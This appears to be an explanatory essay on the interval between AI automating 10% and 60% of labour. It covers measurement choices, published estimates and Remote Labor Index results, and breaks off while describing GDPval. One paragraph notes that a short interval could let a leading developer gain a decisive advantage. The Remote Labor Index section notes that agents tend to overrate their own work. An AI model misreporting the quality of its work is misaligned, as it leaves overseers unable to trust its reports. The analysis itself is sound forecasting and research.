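# How long from AI that can automate 10% of labour to AI that can automate 60%

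## What the question asks and why the interval matters

The 10-to-60 interval is the number of years between when artificial intelligence could do 10% of the work people now do for pay and when it could do 60%. Two forecasters can agree on the year AI reaches 10% and still differ by decades on when it reaches 60%. They would then disagree about how long workers, governments and researchers have between the first unmistakable effects and a general upheaval in how people earn a living.

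In a hypothetical economy where everyone works forty hours a week at the same wage, AI that can automate 10% of labour could do four hours of the average week with no person involved. Those hours would be spread unevenly. AI could do perhaps thirty of a bookkeeper's forty hours, but only the half-hour that a pipe fitter spends on invoices. Most people there would call AI a useful tool. At 60%, AI could do twenty-four hours of the average week, leaving two working days that still need a person. It could do the bookkeeper's whole job, most of a lawyer's, and the parts of the fitter's job that involve diagnosing faults and ordering supplies.

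The contrast is steeper in money terms. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, put the value of automating 20% of work at about $10 trillion a year, because world output is roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour. The same arithmetic gives $5 trillion at 10% and $30 trillion at 60%. In Davidson's simple growth model, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x), because people move to the remaining tasks, and by at most the cube of that, if AI does its own tasks in unlimited quantity. Output would then be 1.1 to 1.4 times today's at 10%, and 2.5 to 16 times at 60%. The upper figures rest on a guess about how much the unautomated tasks limit output, and the simple version of the model leaves out machines and buildings.

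The share of labour that AI can automate can vary widely depending on how it is defined. The unit is the task, such as reconciling an account, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Most American research starts from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and what people do in them. Its entries are broad. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks one entry for economists, teaching economic theory, into much smaller tasks, including preparing slides, grading problem sets and reading students' facial expressions. AI may be able to do only some of these. To add tasks up, Davidson weights each one by what people earned while doing it in 2020. Ten hours of reconciling accounts at $30 an hour then count the same as two hours of contract review at $150, whereas counting hours would give the accounts five times the weight. Fixing the year matters because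 automated work tends to get cheaper, so at current prices its share of the total would shrink just as AI took it over.

### Capability, profit and use

Every task has three dates. The capability date is when an AI system can first do the task without a person. The profitability date is when a firm would first save money by having AI do it, after counting the cost of running the system, fitting it into the work and checking its output. The adoption date is when employers start having AI do it. The 10-to-60 interval runs between capability dates.

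People have confused these dates for as long as the estimates have existed. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. IFOW's *Automation and the future of work* lists this figure alongside later estimates of 9% and 14%. Newspapers read the 47% figure as a forecast of mass unemployment, but Frey and Osborne say they were trying to describe what technology could do, according to Khaleej Times' *The AI revolution will change work. Nobody agrees how*.

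The same thing happened in 2025 with *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimated that AI tools overlap with skills worth 11.7% of US wages, against 2.2% for the computing and technology work where adoption is already visible. It counts a skill as automatable if tools exist that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can use for the relevant tasks. It also says that the index does not predict job losses or the timing of adoption. Fortune (2025) reported that AI was "advanced and cheap enough" to do the work of nearly 12% of US jobs, under a headline about replacing workers. Fortune had turned an estimate of exposure, which is weaker even than capability, into a claim about profit and then about jobs.

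The date when AI could do a task and the date when people use it for that task can be far apart, as drug refills show. Earlier researchers judged that a language model could at least double the speed of authorising refills and informing pharmacies. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared such ratings with its own usage records and found no use of Claude for this task. Across computer and mathematical occupations, the ratings covered 94% of tasks, while Claude's observed use covered 33%. The 94% counts tasks that AI could speed up and the 33% reflects one company's customers, so neither figure measures the share of tasks that AI can automate. But the gap between them gives some idea of how much law, missing software and the need for human checking can delay use.

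Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* criticises most forecasts for scoring what AI could do in principle while neglecting costs, the reorganisation of work and social choices. That criticism is fair for forecasts of employment, but capability is the right thing to measure for the 10-to-60 interval. The problem with the older scores is that they often measure something looser than capability.

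Costs mainly spread out the effects of automation over time. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a burst of automation where AI is already profitable, followed by a slower phase in which the remaining tasks are automated only as systems get cheaper or new business models emerge. It expects AI in the slower phase to remove jobs at less than the economy's ordinary rate of job turnover. Firms can also automate partially. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models automation as a matter of degree, with firms choosing the level of AI accuracy that costs them least. AI capability may therefore advance quickly while job losses stay gradual.

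The interval in adoption can be longer or shorter than the interval in capability. It equals the capability interval, plus the lag between capability and use at 60%, minus that lag at 10%. Regulation that restricts advanced systems most would lengthen the adoption interval. If use lags capability by eight years at 10% but only three years at 60%, the adoption interval is five years shorter than the capability interval. Davidson's fuller *Takeoff speeds report* treats both cases as plausible.

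### What a longer interval buys

The clearest evidence that speed matters on its own comes from a model in *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026). It assumes that AI eventually takes over 35% of labour tasks and varies only how quickly employers adopt it. Displaced workers enter a retraining system that can place a limited number of people each year. When the queue grows, people wait longer, and some leave the labour force for good, through disability insurance or retirement.

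On the slow path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year. On the fast path, it takes 4.4 years and displacement peaks at 8.75%. The share of displaced workers who leave the workforce for good rises from 8% on the slow path to 26% on the fast one. The 8% comes from a survey of displaced American workers, but the capacity of the retraining system is an assumption, and halving it raises the two shares to 24% and 45%. Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner. In this model, the benefit of getting them sooner outweighs the extra harm if full adoption raises labour productivity by more than about 7%, assuming time outside work has some value. These results describe adoption, so they apply to the capability interval only to the extent that employers' use of AI keeps up with what it can do.

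Governments need time because noticing a change, agreeing on a response and putting it in place are all slow. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that many people regard the next few years as a critical window for planning, and recommends better data and pilots of wage insurance and applied training, which make sense under several forecasts. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, find that AI has been improving gradually across a broad range of text-based tasks. They find this somewhat reassuring because gradual change is predictable and gives policymakers time to adapt, but such broad improvement also leaves fewer kinds of work untouched.

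The interval also matters for AI safety. Davidson argues that the best systems available for alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, are those a little weaker than the dangerous ones. A short interval leaves little time to study them, and less time for clear evidence of danger to build up. It also leaves less time for the technology to spread beyond the leading country or company, which makes that leader more likely to gain a decisive advantage.

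A longer interval is not necessarily better, for two reasons. First, Davidson points out that, for a given difficulty of building AI that can do all cognitive work, a longer interval means that useful but weaker systems arrived earlier and had more time to speed up research, so the end point comes sooner. Second, the interval only gives people warning if they can see the progress. If capability took three years to go from 10% to 60% and employers ran four years behind it throughout, AI could do 60% of all work before employers had given it the first 10%, and anyone watching employment statistics would have had almost no notice. Anthropic's March 2026 study found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, which is equally compatible with slow progress in capability and with a long lag in adoption.

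### Distance divided by speed

The 10% and 60% thresholds are conventions with no theoretical basis. Ordinary life goes on at 10% but probably not at 60%. The closest interval studied in depth is Davidson's, which runs from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, meaning work done by the brain or doable remotely. Davidson calls the 20% start fairly arbitrary. At 5%, one or two successes such as self-driving vehicles could account for the whole figure, and by 50% the transformation may already be under way. The first problem applies somewhat to a 10% start, but a 60% finish has the advantage of not depending on the last and hardest tasks. Davidson also counts a task only if firms could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year, so this measure of capability depends partly on when automation becomes profitable.

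What carries over is the method:

interval = distance in capability ÷ average speed of progress

Davidson measures the distance between the two levels of AI by how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) it takes to train the stronger one. If the distance is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the interval is eight years, before allowing for any help AI gives to its own development. If the tasks differ little in difficulty, the distance is short, and AI may cross it quickly even at a modest pace.

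One can also measure distance on the share itself, which requires an assumption about the path it follows. The usual choice is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, steepens and levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the share s in year t is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the year in which the share passes 50% and k is the growth rate. The curve is easiest to handle through odds, the share divided by its complement. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, and at 60% they are 3 to 2, which is 13.5 times as high. Along a logistic curve the odds grow by the same percentage every year, so their natural logarithm, the log-odds, rises in a straight line with slope k. The log-odds are −2.197 at 10% and 0.405 at 60%. The distance is therefore 2.60 and the journey takes 2.60/k years. Going from 10% to 90%, the span that students of technology usually quote, takes 4.39/k years,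 so the 10-to-60 interval is 59% of it. Nearly a third of the interval goes on getting from 10% to 20%.

If AI can never do more than C per cent of work, where C is below 100, the interval lengthens to ln[6(C − 10)/(C − 60)]/k. The two growth rates in the table come from Levy Yeyati's slow and fast paths and are used as illustrations, not as estimates of how fast capability grows.

| Ceiling on the automatable share | 10-to-60 interval | Years if k = 0.3 | Years if k = 1 |
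|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.60/k | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 3.04/k | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 3.58/k | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| 61% | 5.72/k | 19.1 | 5.7 |
| 60% or less | never arrives | – | – |

If AI could automate at most 70% of labour, the wait between 10% and 60% would be a little over a third longer. The wait grows quickly as that ceiling falls further, and at a ceiling of 60% it has no finite length. Physical work is the obvious reason there might be such a ceiling, at least while AI is mostly software.

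The logistic shape is a guess, and early data do little to test it. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, because there is always a long tail of harder ones. If the automatable share is 10% and rising by 2.7 percentage points a year, a logistic curve with no ceiling below 100% has k = 0.3 and reaches 60% in 8.7 years. With the same starting pace on the constant-fraction path, AI takes over 3% of the remaining work each year, and the share reaches 60% in 27 years.

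## How the share of labour AI can automate is defined and measured

The time between AI that can automate 10% of labour and AI that can automate 60% depends on how labour is measured. Suppose a company employs four office workers at $50 an hour and six manual workers at $20 an hour, all working the same hours. If AI can do 75% of each office worker's work and none of the manual work, it can automate 30% of the company's labour measured by hours, or about 47% measured by wages.

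The share of labour AI can automate depends on what is counted. Suppose that in a group of ten workers, AI can do three-quarters of the work of the four office workers and none of the work of the other six. AI cannot do any job from start to finish, so the automatable share of whole jobs is 0%. The share of hours is 30%. If the group earns $320 an hour in total, and the office workers earn $200 of that, AI can do $150 worth of the work, so the share of wages is 47%. The share of office work alone is 75%.

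All four figures are correct, but they imply different intervals between 10% and 60%. Suppose AI can automate no work at first, and the share of office work it can automate then rises by ten percentage points a year, while it can still automate none of the manual work.

| What is counted | Share when AI can do 75% of office work | Office work AI can do when the measure passes 10% | Office work AI can do when the measure passes 60% | 10-to-60 interval |
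|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole jobs | 0% | 100% | never | – |
| Hours | 30% | 25% | never | – |
| Wages | 47% | 16% | 96% | 8 years |
| Office work only | 75% | 10% | 60% | 5 years |

The share of hours can never pass 40%, because office staff work only 40% of the hours. The share of whole jobs stays at zero for ten years and then jumps to 40%. A forecaster who took the start date from the hours row and the end date from the office-work row would get three and a half years, which is not the interval under any of the definitions.

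### What counts as labour, and as doing it

Many forecasts cover only cognitive tasks, which for Davidson include the thinking parts of physical jobs. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), from the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, use a narrower category in *Agents, robots, and us*. They estimate that 65% of US working hours go on activities that need no physical capabilities. AI that could do 60% of this non-physical work could do only 39% of all work. To reach 60% of all working hours without doing any physical work, it would have to do 92% of the non-physical work.

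The share also depends on which year's work is counted. Davidson uses the work people did for pay in 2020. Counting current work instead can hide automation. If the office workers in the example hand three-quarters of their work to AI and fill the time with new tasks that AI can't do, the automatable share of their current work drops from 75% to zero. AI could take over most of the work of 2020 this way without the measure ever reaching 10%. Davidson concedes that the 2020 list will slowly stop describing the economy, because people keep inventing tasks and AI will add to them. This would matter little over a five-year interval but a good deal over a thirty-year one.

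Measures also differ in whether they include work that AI helps a person do or only work it can do alone. If AI halves the time a ten-hour task takes, a person still works five hours on it. A study of exposure may count all ten hours, but a measure of what AI can do without a person would count five at most, and perhaps none if the person has to stay involved throughout.

The required quality and cost are harder to define. An AI that processes nineteen out of twenty invoices correctly might be good enough to replace a clerk, or it might be useless, depending on how much the errors cost and whether anyone can find them without checking every invoice. An AI that does perfect work at ten times the clerk's wage can automate the job in one sense, but no firm would use it.

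Davidson deals with several of these problems at once through the phrase "readily automate". AI can readily perform a task if two things are true:

- It would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and change the workflows so that AI performs the task in practice.
- They could make those changes within one year if they made this one of their priorities.

AI can readily *automate* a task only if there is also the computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone now doing it. If AI could review contracts as well as a lawyer, but there were only enough chips to review a tenth of the world's contracts, it could readily perform contract review but not readily automate it.

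The definition doesn't require firms to have already made the changes needed to automate a task, but it requires more than profitability. For example, it excludes a task if hospitals would need five years to rebuild their record systems before AI could do it, however capable the AI is.

Davidson rejected 5% as a starting point because a few one-off wins could produce it, and 50% as too late. Whether one-off wins could also produce 10% depends on how widely early successes are spread. Chopra and colleagues, who built the Iceberg Index, found about five times as much exposure across office and professional work as in technology occupations alone. If that pattern is right, a share near 10% wouldn't depend on a single product.

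Nobody can directly observe what share of tasks AI can "readily automate". In 2023 Davidson reasoned that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add roughly $500 billion a year to world output. Estimates of the AI market were then between $10 billion and $100 billion, so by this reasoning AI could readily automate less than 1% of those tasks. But market size reflects only what customers have bought. If firms were slow to make profitable changes, the true share was higher, and we cannot tell from sales how much higher.

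### From O\*NET to a percentage

Most estimates take a different route and build the share up from O\*NET's descriptions of work. A recent version of the database covers 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks, or about 18 tasks per occupation. Researchers rate whether AI can do each task, decide how much of the job each task makes up, and then combine occupations using the US government's figures for employment and pay. In symbols:

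automatable share = Σ (workers × pay × task's share of the job × rating) ÷ Σ (workers × pay)

The numerator sums over every task in every occupation, and the denominator sums over every occupation. The rating is 1 if AI can do the task and 0 if it can't. For the company above, the numerator is 4 × $50 × 0.75 × 1 = $150 and the denominator is $320. Leaving pay out of the formula gives the share of hours, provided everyone works the same hours.

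The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. *GPTs are GPTs* defines a task as directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, meaning that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Tasks that would meet this standard only with additional software built around the model go in a separate category. Human raters applied these rules to O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which many occupations share, and to some of the tasks. An early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, then rated every task.

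Sharing activities between occupations greatly reduces the number of ratings needed, but it hides differences in what the work involves. A single rating for "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, can't be right for both a casino cage worker, who cashes cheques for customers at a counter, and an online merchant, who emails confirmations.

The human raters were also guessing about jobs they didn't do. They were experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't come from a range of occupations. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. However, each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters choosing that many at random would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither chose. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.22 for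 direct exposure and 0.65 when tasks that would need extra software were included. The overall percentages are therefore more trustworthy than the rating of any one task.

The weights given to tasks within each job have had less scrutiny than the ratings, but can matter as much. O\*NET labels a task "core" if at least 67% of workers in the occupation say it is relevant and they rate its importance at 3 or more out of 5. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of the others. However, a more important task doesn't necessarily take more time. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising their instruments as highly important, but presumably spend far longer cutting hair.

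In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate how many hours workers spend on each task. O\*NET's surveys record how often workers do each task, but not how long it takes each time. The team asked a language model which task takes longer in each of many pairs, then looked for durations that fit the rankings and add up to a normal working day.

A worker might answer enquiries seven times a day, process forms twice a day and write one report. If an enquiry takes a hours, a form b hours and the report c hours, an eight-hour day requires 7a + 2b + c = 8, with a shorter than b and b shorter than c. If enquiries take 15 minutes, forms 90 minutes and the report three and a quarter hours, the report takes up 41% of the working day, although it is one of ten things the worker does that day. If enquiries take half an hour, forms an hour and the report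 two and a half hours, the report's share is 31%. The rankings narrow the possible durations but don't determine them, so the team also examined the range of possible solutions and collected data from workers in several occupations.

Weighting tasks by time can change an individual job's exposure a lot. Under the core-task weighting, AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, including treatment plans, records and referrals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. Weighting by time lowers exposure for most jobs but raises it for jobs that were already the most exposed, where analysis, research and writing fill much of the day. It also changes 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations.

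### Why older estimates ranged from 9% to 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started the modern debate by estimating that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation. They classified whole occupations rather than adding up tasks. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt confident about and marked each one 1 if state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it couldn't.

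They then picked nine of O\*NET's general measures of what a job requires, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, because they thought these requirements would be hard for machines to meet. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 hand-made labels, using the nine measures as inputs, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations where that probability was high, not a share of tasks or hours.

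Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected to rating whole occupations because people with the same job title do different work. They argued that this method exaggerates the risk, since even high-risk occupations often include many tasks that are hard to automate. They looked instead at the tasks of individual workers in 21 countries and found that 9% of jobs were automatable, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria.

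Suppose AI can do everything one of the made-up company's office workers does and two-thirds of what each of the other three does, so the average is still 75%. Two researchers could agree entirely about what AI can do and still report different shares. A researcher who decides that office work as an occupation is at high risk will count all four jobs, or 40% of the company. A researcher who looks at each person and counts only the jobs AI can do completely will get 10%.

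In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues changed the question again, counting a task as exposed if language models could at least halve the time it takes. They found that about 15% of tasks were exposed to the models alone. Including extra software built on the models raised the share to 47% according to human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. Counting tasks that need the software at half weight gave 31% to 35%. These figures measure help, so they must be converted for comparison with a share of labour that AI can automate. If every task took equally long and AI only halved the time on exposed tasks, 15% exposure would free 7.5% of hours and 47% would free 23.5%. These estimates may be too low, because Eloundou and colleagues noticed in their own test ratings that tasks meeting the 50% threshold tended to be ones where AI could do the core of the task or nearly all of it.

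The kind of work considered at risk also changed. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected creative and social skills to protect jobs for a decade or two, and *The Future of Employment* gives fashion designers as an example of workers whom creativity would protect. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues found that writing and programming skills were associated with higher exposure, and that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. The two studies consider different technologies and count different things, so the change from one estimate to the other wouldn't show AI's progress.

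### Estimates for recent AI

Recent estimates are no closer together. The Iceberg Index's estimate of 11.7% of wages is based on a catalogue of more than 13,000 software tools. Chopra and colleagues, who left out robots, used a language model to infer which skills each tool could perform, then had people review the results. By their count, AI can perform about 16% of the tasks in the government's classification.

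The paper describes its estimate as conservative, because it covers only tools already on the market and ignores what the best models can do in tests. It also calls the estimate an upper bound, because it assumes that a skill shown in one occupation carries over to others. Both descriptions are fair, so it is hard to tell whether the figure is too high or too low. As a check, the paper sorted US states into three groups by predicted exposure in technology work and into three groups by actual use of Anthropic's Claude, and 69% of states fell in the same group both times. This supports the ranking of states but not the national figure, because the ranking would look the same if the true figure were 6% or 25%.

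One month later, Yee and colleagues at McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours, five times the previous figure. Software "agents" account for 44 percentage points, or 68% of non-physical hours, and robots for the other 13, or 37% of physical hours.

They divided about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities and listed the human capabilities each activity requires, such as logical reasoning or fine motor skills. They then compared the level of each capability the work requires with the level technology has reached, including in laboratories. The 57% comes from the more cautious of two scenarios based on expert estimates, and the other gives 65%. Both describe 2024. "Agents" here means machines that do non-physical work and "robots" means machines that do physical work, with or without AI, so the 57% does not measure AI alone.

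Robots explain only part of the gap with the Iceberg Index, since 44% is still nearly four times 11.7%. Most of the rest probably comes from different standards of evidence. Chopra and colleagues count work only if somebody has built a tool for it, while Yee and colleagues count it if technology has matched each of the abilities it draws on. The second test is generous, because a system can read, reason and write at a human level and still fail to complete a piece of work. Tests in which AI attempts whole paid projects avoid this problem, but they cover a much smaller part of the economy.

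How much AI can automate also depends on where the work takes place. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model rate 18,797 tasks for each of 124 countries, taking account of local conditions. They count a task as exposed if available technology could credibly take over a non-trivial part of its labour. The exposed share runs from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Replacing the local ratings with American ones would change 43% of the ratings in low-income countries from unexposed to exposed. A world figure based on American ratings would therefore be too high, at least for what is feasible now.

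A stricter definition would put a figure like China's 61.6% far below the 60% endpoint. Garg and colleagues find that in a typical country, technology could either replace or assist workers in about half of the exposed tasks, with neither clearly more likely. Among the remaining tasks, pure replacement is more common than pure assistance in every country. If 60% of tasks are exposed, pure replacement therefore covers between 15% and 30% of all tasks. In high-income countries, AI plays a material part in a little over 70% of exposed tasks, and ordinary software or machinery handles the rest. Applying 70% to the replacement tasks leaves 10% to 21% of all tasks. This estimate is rough because AI's role may differ between replacement and assistance.

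Some evidence supports the country ratings. In 11 of the 12 countries that the team had held back for testing, they were better than fixed industry scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was. For single tasks, though, their standardised association with actual use of Claude was tiny, at about 0.02.

OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) estimates what will happen to jobs. It sorts 921 US occupations into four groups: about 18% of jobs are at relatively high risk of automation in the short term, 24% will be reorganised and may shrink, 12% could grow, and 46% face less immediate change. The sorting depends on how exposed an occupation is to AI, whether it needs a person for legal, physical or personal reasons, and how much more of its output customers would buy if the price fell. The 18% therefore depends on law and demand as well as on what AI can do. Court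 reporters, for example, rank near the top for exposure, but in most jurisdictions a human still has to certify the transcript.

The exposure part of the framework is also older than its date suggests, because Richmond reuses the ratings from 2023. Averaging the published scores across the four groups gives a theoretical exposure of about 54% of working time. OpenAI's "realised" exposure, which draws on work-related ChatGPT conversations from late 2025, averages about 14%. This measure compares how often a task turns up in conversations with how much of the economy's working time it takes, so even the 14% isn't the share of work that AI is doing. A task that makes up 1% of working time and 1% of conversations counts as fully realised, even if people still do nearly all of it by hand.

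Some indices also include adoption in the score. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) multiplies AI's ability at each task by how well the task fits an automated workflow and by an assumed adoption curve. The curve for the San Francisco Bay Area rises from 0.60 in 2025 to 0.91 in 2030, so every occupation's score there rises by about half even if AI's abilities don't improve. The time from 10% to 60% on an index like this would mostly reflect the assumed adoption curve.

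### Why both ends need the same definition

Depending on these choices, recent AI can fall below the 10% threshold, above it, or close to 60%. If AI still needs a person for even a fifth of the work in the Iceberg Index, its share of wages falls from 11.7% to 9.4%, and the interval had not begun in 2025. In McKinsey's cautious scenario, AI and other machines were three percentage points short of 60% in 2024, and in the faster one they had already passed it. Using the Iceberg Index as the start and McKinsey's estimate as the end would imply that nearly the whole interval took a month. Models have improved a lot since these estimates, so both approaches would probably give higher figures today.

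On the log-odds scale, the estimates from the two definitions, 9.4% and 57%, are 2.55 apart, while 10% and 60% are 2.60 apart. Switching definitions therefore moves the apparent position of AI by almost the entire interval. This corresponds to about eight and a half years at a growth rate of k = 0.3, or two and a half years at k = 1.

A looser definition need not change the length of the interval, as long as the forecaster uses it consistently. Suppose the odds (the share of labour AI can automate divided by the share it can't) are always twelve times as high under the looser definition as under the stricter one. On a logistic path, log-odds rise by the same amount each year, so the share under the looser definition reaches both 10% and 60% earlier by the same number of years.

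That stops being true when the definitions have different ceilings. If AI can do only non-physical work but the share is measured against all hours, the share levels off at 65% on McKinsey's split. The interval is then 4.19/k instead of 2.60/k, or about 60% longer. For estimating how long society has between the two levels, the most useful measure is the share of all labour that AI could do without a person, weighted by the wages or hours of a fixed year. No published estimate uses quite that measure. The task-based estimates come closest, but most of them include work where AI only helps a person, and several include automation by machines that aren't AI.

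## How fast AI's success rate on paid projects has risen

Task ratings depend on someone's opinion of what AI could do. The Remote Labor Index tests this more directly, by giving AI 240 freelance projects that clients once paid for and judging whether a client would accept the results. In the year after its launch in October 2025, the best AI's success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. At that pace, going from 10% to 60% would take about ten months. The projects are a small and unusual part of the economy, so the success rate is weak evidence of what share of all labour AI can automate, but the speed of its rise may be more informative.

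### What the index tests

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the index with the data company Scale AI. They hired 358 experienced freelancers through the website Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each sample had to include the brief, any files needed for the job and the finished product. The freelancers supplied 550 projects. The team discarded the unsuitable ones and added a few from elsewhere, which left 240. One project is to make a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another is to make a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, using a voice-over supplied with the brief.

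The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some much bigger ones, with costs reaching $10,000 or more, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. They also left out work that judges can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, so the index leans towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

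The test evaluates an AI agent, which is a model plus the software that lets it use a computer over many steps. The agent gets the brief and the files, and delivers a finished product. Human judges compare this with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. Every project counts equally, so a $200 job affects the rate as much as a $10,000 one.

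Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the three judges who vote on each project agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement was likely anyway, because nearly every project failed at first. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Still, most of the early failures don't seem to have been borderline. Scale Labs attributed 46% of them to amateurish quality and 36% to incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too soon. The few successes were mostly in audio, logos and adverts, report writing and data retrieval.

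### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects (six out of 240). By mid-February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.17%, or ten projects. Around the start of July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates for three newer models: 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

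Some outlets, including The Decoder, reported 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes this figure to US export controls, which interrupted the test after 218 projects. Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1%. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22 projects, its success rate would have been 14.6%. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes out of all 240 projects, so the Center probably ran the missing ones later.

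Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, the highest result so far. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

On the log-odds scale, the best score rose from −3.66 (2.5%) to −0.35 (41.3%) in a little over twelve months. That is a rise of 3.31, or 0.27 a month. At that rate, going from 10% to 60%, a rise of 2.60, takes just under ten months. A straight line through the two end points puts the index at 10% in April 2026 and at 60% in February 2027. AI has already covered 71% of the log-odds distance from 10% to 60%, so only the rest is a forecast.

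The answer changes a lot if one picks a shorter period:

| Period | Best score | Rise in log-odds per month | Implied 10-to-60 interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 to mid-February 2026 | 2.5% to 4.17% | 0.15 | 17 months |
| Mid-February to start of July 2026 | 4.17% to 15.8% | 0.32 | 8 months |
| Start of July to late September 2026 | 15.8% to 21.3% | 0.12 | 21 months |
| Late September to 9 November 2026 | 21.3% to 41.3% | 0.71 | 4 months |
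| Whole period | 2.5% to 41.3% | 0.27 | 10 months |

The late-September date is approximate. Opus 5.5 was on the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* by 29 September but may have come out earlier, which would make the rise in the third row faster and the rise in the fourth slower. Treating July to November as one period avoids this problem and gives a figure of eight and a half months.

The four-month and 21-month figures mostly reflect when companies happened to release their big models. A forecaster would have seen a slowdown in October and a sharp acceleration by mid-November. The 17-month figure is weak because it depends on four projects. Log-odds are very sensitive near zero, so going from six successes to ten counts for more than going from 15.8% to 21.3%, which takes about thirteen extra projects. The whole-year figure is less sensitive to a few projects. It would be about nine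 months if Manus had succeeded on four projects at launch, and about eleven if it had succeeded on eight.

All this assumes that AI will eventually be able to do nearly every project in the index. If it could never do more than 70% of them, the same two scores would imply an interval of twelve months.

### How much of the rise came from better agent software

The test conditions changed as well as the models. At launch, the agents had a budget of $30 and one hour per project, on computers with little of the relevant software. For the summer 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave them 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip where needed, and more than 30 professional applications. The budget rose to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

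The Center also added a second agent to act as a demanding client. It opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends them back until they pass or the money runs out. The Center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

If these changes alone would have doubled the launch score to 5%, the rise due to better models would be 0.21 a month, and the interval would be twelve months instead of ten. If the changes would have tripled the score to 7.5%, the interval would be fifteen months. Rerunning the 2025 models with the 2026 software would show which assumption is closer.

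Some evidence suggests that the setup was not the main obstacle. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the index's developers had already installed more software and greatly extended the time limit before they tested Claude Opus 4.5. The model still scored only 3.75%. In the summer tests, Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of software, though with three times the budget.

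Employers will use models and agent software together, so better software is real progress and its contribution shouldn't be removed completely. But giving an agent more than an hour for a job that takes a professional a day and a half is a correction that can only be made once, so the underlying pace is probably a little slower than 0.27 a month. I read the index as implying ten to fifteen months to go from 10% to 60%.

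### Two tests closer to office work

OpenAI built GDPval to cover more of the economy. It includes 44 occupations that people do largely on computers, all from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, an official answers an enquiry about a government savings plan. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and most consist of research and writing. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

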